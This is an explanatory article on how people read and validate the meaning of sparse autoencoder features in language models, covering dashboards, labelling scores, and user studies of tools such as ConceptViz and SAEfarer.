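# Can Users Validate the Meaning of Sparse Autoencoder Features? Interface Design and the Evidence from User Studies

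## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how do people decide what it means?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person might understand, called features. Each feature responds to some inputs and stays at zero on almost all others. Features don't come with names, so a person or another language model has to look at what each one responds to and write a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "sports statistics". The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal parts. Researchers have used features to change what a model writes, trace the steps of a computation and search training data. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) observe in *Measuring Sparse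 Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that almost all of this work starts with characterising each feature. A wrong label is easy to miss because it usually fits some of the evidence.

### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into four topics and has activation vectors of 768 numbers. Any information this model has computed about a word by a given layer, such as that it names a football club, must be encoded in those 768 numbers.

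In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron. Trying to interpret a model by finding what makes each neuron respond usually works poorly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

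The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Because most of those concepts are absent from any given text, it can store each one as its own combination of neurons, with only occasional interference. Bricken and colleagues also found a reason that does not depend on the model running out of room. Suppose a network has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts A's word correctly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so here it favours the neuron with two meanings.

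An SAE gives up the neuron as the unit of description and looks for directions instead, a direction being a fixed recipe of amounts spread over all the numbers in the vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of the network as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

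The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a table of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, has one number per feature, called the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature responds to this token. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own column in $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, a direction with as many entries as $\mathbf{x}$. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds the results and some further offsets to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues trained has 6,144 features but allows only 8 to be active on any one token, so it has to rebuild the 768 numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ from eight directions.

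Training adjusts the weights to make a single quantity small:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term counts the active features, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty for each one. SAEs differ mainly in how they force activations to zero. Early ones turned negative values into zero (the ReLU function) and penalised the total size of the activations. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, while the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope* zero out any activation below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

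The two terms of the training objective reward accurate reconstruction and the use of few parts. Neither rewards a feature for having a meaning that a person could state, so whether features are intelligible has to be established separately. In their survey of 138 SAE studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a label as a hypothesis about how a feature behaves. Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly contains. Most other writers use "feature" for the unit. Lieberum and colleagues' caution is sensible, though, because the reconstruction is never perfect. When Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with their main SAE's reconstruction of it, they recovered 79% of what the layer contributed to the model's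 predictions.

*Gemma Scope* alone contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features. At five minutes a feature, one person would need 2.5 million hours to label them. So researchers present the evidence for each feature on a single page in a standard format, and use language models to write most first drafts of labels.

### The feature dashboard, panel by panel

That page is the feature dashboard. A fairly typical example is the website Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 10 of an SAE for layer 34 of Google's model Gemma-2-27B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the label at the top, "testing". The evidence comes from 24,576 stretches of text of 128 tokens each, a little over three million tokens in total.

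Most people start with the top-activating examples, which are short snippets of text on which the feature responds most strongly, with the responsible token marked. These examples can rule out a bad label. If the label is "testing" and the ten strongest snippets are about cooking, the label is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a label is right. Short snippets can also mislead, because a feature's activation on a word can depend on text outside the snippet. For this reason, the five PhD students who tried SAEfarer, the dashboard that Kerrigan and colleagues built, often asked to see the whole article. When a user tests a copied snippet in the tool, the activations may not match the ones on display.

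Examples from lower activation ranges reveal labels that are too narrow, and sometimes a second meaning. In SAEfarer, the strongest examples of one feature all concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern troop deployments, threats and international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. At lower activations it still responds to space probes, but also to Star Trek fans and to the verb "shuttled" in a story with no spacecraft. Bricken and colleagues had seen many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples, so they divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

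The activation histogram shows how often the feature activates at each strength. Readers can use it to judge how much of the feature's activity falls in ranges they haven't read. Ten examples that fit a label perfectly are weaker evidence for it if they come from a thin tail of the histogram. Many dashboards also give the activation density, the share of all text on which the feature is active, which can expose a poor label before anyone reads an example. If a feature labeled "commas" fires on only one token in a million, it must miss nearly all commas, because commas are far more common than that.

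The next panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The software scores them by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights the model uses to score possible next tokens. For the Gemma feature, the top entries are " testing" at 3.59, " Testing" at 2.70 and " tests" at 2.64, while the most suppressed token, "monger", reaches only −0.82. So the feature pushes the model towards writing words like "testing". The one-word label "testing" could therefore describe either the text the model has just read or the word it is about to write.

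A label that describes only the input can miss what a unit does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or might keep count of sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. The panel is less reliable for deep models, because its calculation ignores the layers between a feature and the output scores, and there may be many. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature acts on those scores almost directly.

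An automatic label can alert readers to a pattern they overlooked, but it is poor confirmation of a pattern they already saw, because the labelling model was usually given much the same evidence. One labelling method on Neuronpedia gives the model 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten most promoted output words. One recent label from this method is just the model's working notes, which list some tokens and then state a plan to look for what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200, which explains why most of these labels are published without anyone reading them first. They also found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be specific but too narrow, while labels written from the whole range of examples can be too vague to be informative.

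All the example snippets on a dashboard are there because the feature fired on them, so only the custom text box lets a reader find cases where the feature should fire but doesn't. For example, someone who thinks they have found a feature for harmful requests, a case from Tian and colleagues, can type in ten harmful requests and count how many activate it. They can also try near misses, such as a harmless question about a dangerous subject, to see whether the feature is less specific than its label suggests.

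Some tools also let users steer the model by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model writes. If turning up a feature labeled "Arabic script" produces English recipes, something is wrong with the label or the feature. It is harder to say whether producing Arabic text would confirm the label.

### From Anthropic's browser to Neuronpedia

This layout goes back to October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a feature browser alongside their paper. The browser covered 90 SAEs. For each feature, it showed examples at several levels of activation, the output words the feature promoted, and coloured underlines marking the tokens that the model predicted worse or better when the researchers removed the feature. A second view listed all the features active on a given text. Kerrigan and colleagues believe the browser was the first tool for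 ranking and exploring SAE features, and they modelled parts of their own tool on it.

People outside Anthropic quickly copied its dashboard. In 2024 Callum McDougall released sae-vis, an open-source library that the *sae-vis announcement post* describes as a way to make dashboards like Anthropic's. It offers one view centred on a feature and another centred on a prompt the user supplies. Decode Research then adapted the library into *SAEDashboard*, which produces dashboards in bulk and in a form that Neuronpedia can host. Johnny Lin had started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a site for crowdsourcing explanations of neurons. By late 2026 it offered search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, including releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and had become where most people outside the large laboratories would come across a feature dashboard.

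Kerrigan and colleagues single out testing on custom text and steering as the two functions that set Neuronpedia apart from the earlier tools. These additions are important for validation, which means testing a label against evidence that could show it to be wrong. Readers of the 2023 browser could only inspect what its makers had computed, but Neuronpedia users can enter their own text to look for cases where a label fails.

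People usually work down the page. They read the strongest examples, guess what the feature means, check the guess against weaker examples, type in new text and, where the tool allows, steer the model. For the shuttle feature above, someone might first guess "the Space Shuttle" and widen that to "spacecraft" after reading weaker examples. Seeing "shuttled" might then make them suspect that the feature partly tracks the word rather than the subject. Typing "the airport shuttle was late" would help settle that.

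Lamsiyah and colleagues grade how well the evidence supports a label. Support is weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the label also predicts where the feature will and will not respond in unseen text. Stronger support requires hard negatives (texts that resemble the label's subject but should not activate the feature), counterexamples, and proof that the label distinguishes this feature from similar ones. Someone who guesses a label from examples and stops there, as dashboard layouts allow, has only weak support for it, however striking the examples are.

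### What makes a label correct

Bricken and colleagues asked three questions about their Arabic-script feature that together give a workable definition of a correct label. They asked whether the text is usually in Arabic script when the feature is active, whether the feature is usually active when the text is in Arabic script, and whether the feature affects the model's output in a way that fits the label.

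A label's coverage is the share of a feature's activating inputs that the label describes. (Bricken and colleagues call it specificity.) For their Arabic-script feature, the label "Arabic script" covers 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, though Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Coverage is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Sensitivity is how often a feature activates on inputs that fit its apparent meaning. In a sample of text, the Arabic feature failed to respond to five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic-script feature responded in exactly those places. When the researchers held the original feature at a high value, the model's text changed to match the label.

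An invented example shows how much coverage and sensitivity can differ from what a reader sees. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 passages through a model, and a feature fires on 200 of them. The proposed label fits 160 of the 10,000 passages, and the feature fires on 120 of those 160.

| Invented example | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 120 | 80 | 200 |
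| Feature is silent | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Sensitivity is 120 out of 160, or 75%. The label does not fit two in every five firings, but the ten strongest examples may all be among the 120 it does fit, in which case the top of the dashboard shows no errors. A vaguer label does not solve the problem. Widening the label to fit all 200 firings raises coverage to 100%, but if the wider label fits 1,000 passages, sensitivity falls to 20%.

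How much weak firings should count is debatable. Bricken and colleagues point out that large activations change the model's predictions more than small ones, so interpreting the strong activations correctly matters most. This argument is nearly conclusive for their one-layer model, but they concede that it rests on conjecture for deeper models. Someone who wants to know what mainly drives the model's output could reasonably weight coverage by activation strength, which might raise it from 60% to 90%. But for someone who wants an alarm that sounds whenever the feature is active, every firing counts, including the weak ones.

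Low sensitivity can also have more than one cause. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, against a rule that recognises random base64 strings. The correlation was only 0.38. They attributed most of the mismatch to the rule rather than to the feature, because the rule also matched hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. In other cases, the label may describe the examples fairly, but the feature activates on only an arbitrary part of the texts that fit the label. Tian and colleagues try to isolate this second kind of failure by testing without a label. They have a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, then count how many of them activate it. Many features that look interpretable do badly on this test.

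### Scores, and what a study can measure

Researchers have millions of labels to check, so they mostly use a language model to judge them. The older measure is the simulation score, which OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. A judge model reads the label and a text, then predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 of the labels, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object that the measure adds a second opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns.

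Paulo and colleagues object to simulation scoring for a different reason. An SAE feature is inactive on well over 99.9% of text, but a simulation score usually comes from a small sample that relies heavily on the strongest examples. They prefer to test whether a label helps distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. For the detection score, a judge sees only the label and a mix of texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Their comparisons used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. Detection also costs about one-sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation.

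This score can miss low sensitivity, as the invented example shows. A judge who applies the original label perfectly accepts about 60 of 100 activating passages. Of 100 silent passages drawn at random, the judge wrongly accepts fewer than one, because only 40 of the 9,800 silent passages fit the label. That makes about 80% correct overall, and the score would hardly change if the feature's sensitivity were perfect. With the vague label, which fits 1,000 passages, the same judge accepts all 100 activating passages and about 8 of the silent ones, for a score of 96%. The vague label scores higher even though its sensitivity is only 20%, compared with 75% for the original. Hard negatives would reverse much of that advantage, and Paulo and colleagues themselves list the choice of silent examples among the things that need refining.

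All these measures concern labels. A study of people and interfaces can measure three other things, which are easy to confuse. For instance, Feldhus and Kopf's overview of human evaluation groups correctness, preference, readability and plausibility together.

Satisfaction is whether users like the tool. After using SAEfarer, the five PhD students completed the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Their scores averaged 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". The questionnaire does not measure whether users understood a feature correctly, and some of the students complained that they could not reproduce the behaviour of certain features with test cases.

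Agreement means that people reach the same verdict as each other or as an automatic score. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described the activating tokens in sample texts, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.60 with simulation scores. Such agreement is useful if the aim is to replace human raters with cheaper ones. It doesn't show that the raters were right, because people who look at the same ten snippets can all make the same mistake. For example, five users could all write "nuclear weapons" for the SAEfarer feature that also responds to troop deployments.

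Accuracy is whether participants are right, and measuring it requires an answer that does not come from them. Anyone can check whether a feature fired by running new text through the model and the SAE, so a study can ask people to predict activations and compare their predictions with the real ones. Whether a given passage fits the description "international conflict" is a matter of human judgement, so a study of accuracy also needs separate raters who have not seen what the feature did.

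## What have user studies of feature-browsing tools found?

Two studies come closest to testing whether a feature browser helps people validate what features mean. In *ConceptViz* (2025), Li, Wen and colleagues report testing the tool of that name with 12 computer science students. Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students. Both groups rated the tools favorably, but neither team measured how often participants were right about a feature, so the ratings are evidence only of satisfaction. The interviews are more informative because some users described where their attempts to check a feature failed.

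### How ConceptViz works

ConceptViz lets users start from a concept and look for a feature that matches it, whereas a dashboard starts from a feature and leaves the reader to find its meaning. Li and colleagues built it on the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B, using one SAE for each of the model's 26 layers. Each SAE has 16,384 features, for about 426,000 in all. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote them after reading the text that most strongly activated each feature.

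Li and colleagues divide the work into identification, interpretation and validation. For identification, the user types a concept such as "superhero". An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, compares the query with every label. ConceptViz then takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels, ranks the SAEs by how many labels each contributes to each set, and averages the three ranks to recommend a layer. Because a word like "interest" could mean a bank rate or a hobby, GPT-4o also suggests clearer wordings.

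Users interpret features on a two-dimensional map that places features with similar labels close together. Clicking on a feature opens the usual evidence and a chart that plots sample texts by two ranks: how strongly each text activates the feature and how closely it resembles the label. If the label is good, the texts should lie near the diagonal. A text that activates the feature strongly without resembling the label suggests low coverage, while a text that resembles the label but hardly activates the feature suggests low sensitivity. The chart helps users find the examples most likely to refute the label, which they could easily miss on an ordinary dashboard. Its measure of resemblance is crude, though, because it compares the label with the overall meaning of a passage. It would be nearly useless for a feature labeled "commas".

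In the validation stage, users type their own text and see the feature's activation on each token. They can also select a token to find other features that activate strongly on it, or steer the model at several strengths and compare its continuations.

The search method limits what this last stage can achieve, because it matches queries to feature labels rather than activations. If GPT-4o-mini mislabeled the feature that responds best to superheroes, the search will probably miss it, and users will test features whose labels already sounded right. Those tests can't reveal the missing feature, although they can rule out bad candidates. Retrieving features by token partly avoids this problem because it uses activations.

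### The superhero example

Li and colleagues illustrate the tool with two scenarios, which two domain experts carried out separately from the user study. In one, the expert examines a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart highlights a text that activates the feature strongly but does not resemble the label, because it uses "plant" to mean a factory. The expert suspects that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant", and tests on more text containing the word support this. But testing whether the feature also responds to the topic would require passages about plants that never use the word, such as descriptions of ferns and mosses.

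The other scenario makes better use of custom text. The expert searches for "superhero", chooses the SAE for layer 11 and picks feature 6610, labeled "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The feature responds strongly to superhero names. When the expert steers the model with the prompt "My favorite hero is", a high setting produces names such as "Dr. Strange" and a lower one produces more general characters. Many users would probably accept the label by now.

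Instead, the expert selects names such as Superman and Batman and asks which other features respond to them. Three of the returned features belong to clusters headed "technical", "medical" and "scientific", and the strongest examples of one of them, feature 12945, have nothing in common. Feature 9638 is a more plausible alternative to feature 6610. It lies near 6610 on the map, and its top tokens concern films about heroes.

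To tell the two features apart, the expert needs names that fit only one of the descriptions. More superhero names would not help, because Superman is both a hero and a film character. Feature 9638 responds to Harry Potter, who is from a film franchise but isn't a superhero. It does not respond to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concludes that 9638 is specific to characters from entertainment franchises and that 6610 captures heroes in general.

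The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is decent, though testing a few more names would strengthen it. Sun Wukong may be rare in the model's training text, and the feature might also respond to franchise villains or to actors. The evidence for the second half is weaker. If 6610 captures heroes in general, it should respond to Hercules, but the written account gives only its responses to superheroes. If it does not respond to Hercules either, the original label was right and the expert's replacement is worse.

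### What the 12 students did

The user study could have shown whether people who did not build the tool would test features this carefully. All 12 students had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a concept they chose, aiming to find and validate at least one meaningful feature. They spent the last 20 minutes on a questionnaire and interview.

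Participants rated the questionnaire's ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Mean ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the system again. Of the 120 answers, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and four were neutral.

The ratings are too uniform to show which parts of the tool helped most. Steering scored 4.58 and the custom-text view 4.42, a difference of two points in total across 12 participants. All ten statements they rated were also worded in the tool's favour, and the people who asked for the ratings had built the tool. Participants agreed that the custom-text view "helps me verify the correspondence between features and concepts", but people can feel that a check helped them even when they reached the wrong answer.

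The "negative emotions" task produced no accuracy score. Scoring it would have been difficult because features for anger, grief or fear might all qualify, and there are 26 layers to search. Li and colleagues could still have measured agreement by counting how many students chose the same feature, and they had asked participants for consent to record their results.

Some comments bear more directly on validation. One participant valued seeing texts where the feature's activation did not match how closely the text resembled the label. Another said that users sometimes need several attempts at steering before they find anything meaningful. Repeated attempts are normal in exploration, but they weaken steering as a test, because someone who keeps changing the prompt until an output fits the label will usually get one that does.

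Li and colleagues acknowledge that their participants already knew about SAEs and so may not have had the difficulties novices would, and that guided tasks designed to demonstrate the tool's core functions may not resemble real research. They also acknowledge that the tool depends on the quality of the SAEs and the automatic labels, and they expect users to catch errors by exploring and checking. In their abstract, they say ConceptViz helps researchers build "more accurate mental models" of features, but the study did not test this.

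### How SAEfarer chooses features to show

SAEfarer has the narrower purpose of helping people find features associated with a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. The news classifier's four topics are World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix from only the articles in which the feature activates on at least one token. This table counts those articles by true topic and predicted topic.

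The user picks a predicted topic and a true topic, and the tool ranks features by the share of their activating articles that have that pair of topics. If a feature activates on 200 articles and 30 of them are Sci/Tech articles that the model classified as Business, its score for that error is 15%. Users can also choose "any" or "different" in place of a topic. Choosing "any" as the predicted topic and "different" as the true topic ranks features by the share of their activating articles that the model misclassified.

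This narrows 6,144 features to a short list without relying on automatic labels. Each row of SAEfarer's feature table has a number, small charts and the feature's strongest example, so users have to work out the meaning themselves. Wrong labels therefore can't mislead them, but the study also couldn't test whether people notice wrong labels.

Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their ranking counts a weak activation as much as a strong one, and that a feature can co-occur with an error without causing it. For example, a feature ranked high for Business errors might simply activate on articles about technology companies, which are hard to classify anyway.

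The five participants all did research on interpretability or explainability and were familiar with SAEs. Each joined a two-hour video call that began with a tutorial and practice on another model. The practice questions had right answers, but only about how to use the tool and read its charts. Participants then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely, guided by example questions such as which features correlate with mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues then interviewed them and used thematic analysis, sorting the comments in the transcripts into recurring topics. This method is good for finding out what bothered people, but it does not produce an error rate.

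### Why checks in SAEfarer failed

Participants generally found the rankings helpful and clear, although it was not obvious to them that sorting error rates in ascending order would put the features on which the model does best first. They asked to see the full article for two reasons. For some features with high error rates, the model's errors seemed reasonable from the snippets, and participants couldn't tell without the whole article whether the model had misclassified it or the dataset had labeled it with the wrong topic. In other cases, the few words on either side of the activating token weren't enough to show what the feature represented.

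Missing text is also why a copied snippet can fail to reproduce an activation. Each layer of the model mixes information from the rest of the text into a word's activation vector. The news classifier is a version of BERT, which uses the words both before and after a token. For example, an article might open with a NASA launch and later say "the shuttle leaves on Thursday". In the full article, the vector for "shuttle" reflects the earlier mention of NASA, and a spacecraft feature activates. If the user pastes in only the later sentence, "shuttle" could just as well mean an airport bus. The vector changes and the activation may disappear, even though the SAE and the tool are working correctly.

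A user's test can therefore fail for at least three reasons. The interpretation may be wrong, the snippet may lack necessary context, or the feature may have no consistent meaning. The full article would help the user tell which explanation is right, because they could check whether the activation returns and then delete sentences until it disappears. This would also show what the feature depends on. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to evaluate their understanding of a feature.

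Some participants blamed the SAE for their failed tests and for features with no clear pattern, and one predicted that the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". In response, Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other SAE sizes and levels of sparsity, using newer designs, and ignoring padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. These changes might well help, but a failed test is poor evidence against the SAE when incomplete snippets can produce the same failure. Kerrigan and colleagues report missing context and SAE quality as separate topics, but some of the complaints may have had the same cause.

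Most participants also wanted to see every feature that activates on a given text. This would help with validation, because when a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, a neighbouring feature may activate instead, as Bricken and colleagues found with the Arabic prefix "al-".

### What the ratings can support

Neither study compared its tool with another, used features with known meanings, or included deliberately wrong labels. Without a comparison, Li and colleagues can't say whether ConceptViz works better than Neuronpedia or a plain list of examples. And with no wrong labels to catch, a participant who accepted everything on the screen could have given the same ratings as one who checked carefully.

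The ratings do support the more modest claim that people who already know about SAEs can learn these tools in a short session and are willing to use them. Even this evidence is imprecise for SAEfarer, which has only five usability scores (90, 70, 80, 80 and 75). Their average is 79, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 88.

Small formative studies like these are still worth doing because they help designers find faults while they can still fix them. Five people were enough to expose the problem with snippets. If Kerrigan and colleagues had started with a large accuracy experiment, they might have marked participants wrong for errors caused by the missing text. They describe their study as a pilot meant to assess usability and find improvements. They also note that five PhD students may not explore a model as professionals would, and that they did not observe anyone using the tool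 over a long period or on their own data.

Measuring accuracy is also slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants explained two features of a vision SAE, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, and predicted how strongly each would respond to images. The researchers cut the response scale to three levels to make the task easier, but the two features still took 25 minutes on average, longer than the 20-minute task in the ConceptViz study.

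### Studies that scored people's answers

Other researchers have scored people against known answers, but they tested labels or hypotheses rather than browsers. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary written labels with a compact notation that states a pattern explicitly, such as a time followed by the exact text "p.m.". They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each label, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the notation.

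This method reveals mistakes that a satisfaction rating would miss. One participant took a written label about hours written with "p.m." to mean any time in the evening, and left out the "p.m." that the feature required. But Boggust and colleagues chose features that had accurate labels in both formats, so their result shows how well people understand correct labels and leaves open whether people would notice wrong ones.

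*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a simpler human test. Three annotators each saw labels for 50 features, with two similar texts per label, and chose the text that activated the feature. With the best labelling method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether hypotheses drawn from SAE features help people tell early stages of a model's training from late ones. In 277 responses from 32 volunteers, most of the feature-based hypotheses improved accuracy. However, several features were too subtle for people to distinguish in short texts, and the paper concluded that features people find interesting are "much harder for users to use on a downstream task". If that holds more widely, high ratings for a feature browser are a poor guide to what its users can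 do with the features they find.

| Study | People | Comparison | Source of right answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 12 students | None | None | Mean ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students | None | None for feature meanings | Usability score of 79 out of 100; interview themes |
| Boggust and colleagues | 24 AI experts | Two label formats | Real activations | Notation as good or better on 9 of 12 features |
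| *SAEExplainer* | 3 annotators | Several labelling methods | Real activations | 43.67 of 50 correct with the best method |
| *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 32 volunteers | Hypotheses from features and from a language model | Actual stage of training | Most feature-based hypotheses improved accuracy |

### Interfaces without a user test

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces for inspecting or changing the internals of AI models, only three of which are for lay users. Three others, ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer, are for exploring SAE features, and of these only ConceptViz came with a user study.

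In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues demonstrate SAE Semantic Explorer with their own examples. The tool takes a prepared list of concepts, finds features with similar Neuronpedia labels, and draws the relationships between those features. In one example, searching for "fox" in successive layers returns features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Yan and colleagues say that relying on automatic labels is a key limitation.

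Concept Explorer, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, has a more serious labelling problem. They used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 features of a small language model, then arranged the labels on a map with several levels of detail. The labelling prompt put double angle brackets around each activating token, and some of the labels describe these brackets as if they were part of the original text. The paper's demonstration also lists placeholder markers made of these brackets among the concepts it reveals. Most likely, GPT-5 mini treated the highlighting as content. The map can't expose this error because it groups features by their labels, so several features with the same mistake in their labels will look like a coherent cluster. Users can't check a label by typing in new text either, because Concept Explorer works from stored labels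 and top-activating examples.

The highest-stakes interface may be the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where Dugan, McDougall and colleagues turn a detector of AI-written text into a simple classifier built on labeled features. A user pastes in a document and sees the features that pushed the verdict towards "AI" or "human". A card for each feature shows its label, the label's accuracy score, the feature's contribution to the verdict, and the number of human-written and AI-written training documents that activate it. Users can also raise the minimum label score, which limits the detector to features with better-scoring labels but may make it less accurate.

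Dugan and colleagues tested the labels with a language model in place of a user. They gave Gemini one label at a time and told it to rewrite a document, removing only what the label described. The resulting changes in the detector's output correlated with the effect of switching the features off directly, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on general text. These results suggest that the labels carry information about what drives the detector's verdict, but they don't show that an instructor or a journal editor could use the cards to spot a bad label.

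Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of the features and found that about half had essentially perfect labels, while the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. They give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score, despite its low sensitivity on new text. A user could discover the missing condition by pasting in a sentence with "Tom" but no "Hello", though Dugan and colleagues did not study whether users would think to try this.

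## Why can convincing examples give the wrong meaning?

A careful reader can find a label that fits every example on a dashboard and still be wrong, because the software selects which examples to show. It draws them from one body of text, usually picks those with the strongest activations, and leaves out every passage where the feature does not activate. Readers also make mistakes, such as settling for a vague label or seeing a pattern in a chance resemblance. A better choice of examples would expose some of these errors, but finding others requires testing new text or intervening on the model.

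### One neuron with three meanings

The best-known case involves neurons rather than SAE features. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The researchers picked neurons at random from the model's final layer and found the ten sentences in a given source that activated each neuron most strongly.

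In the Quora data, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list was coherent, so someone who saw only one would have had good reason to label the neuron confidently.

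To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in 87 sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. Some sets held a neuron's top sentences, some held the top sentences for a random direction in the model's activation space, and the rest held randomly drawn sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

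The top sentences for randomly chosen directions in BERT looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to think BERT uses those directions for anything. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has any meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, and sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are often close neighbours, so they resemble each other. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and the ten northernmost in Egypt are on or near the Mediterranean coast, but "north" doesn't mean "mountains" or "coast". The towns furthest in any other compass direction would also have something in common.

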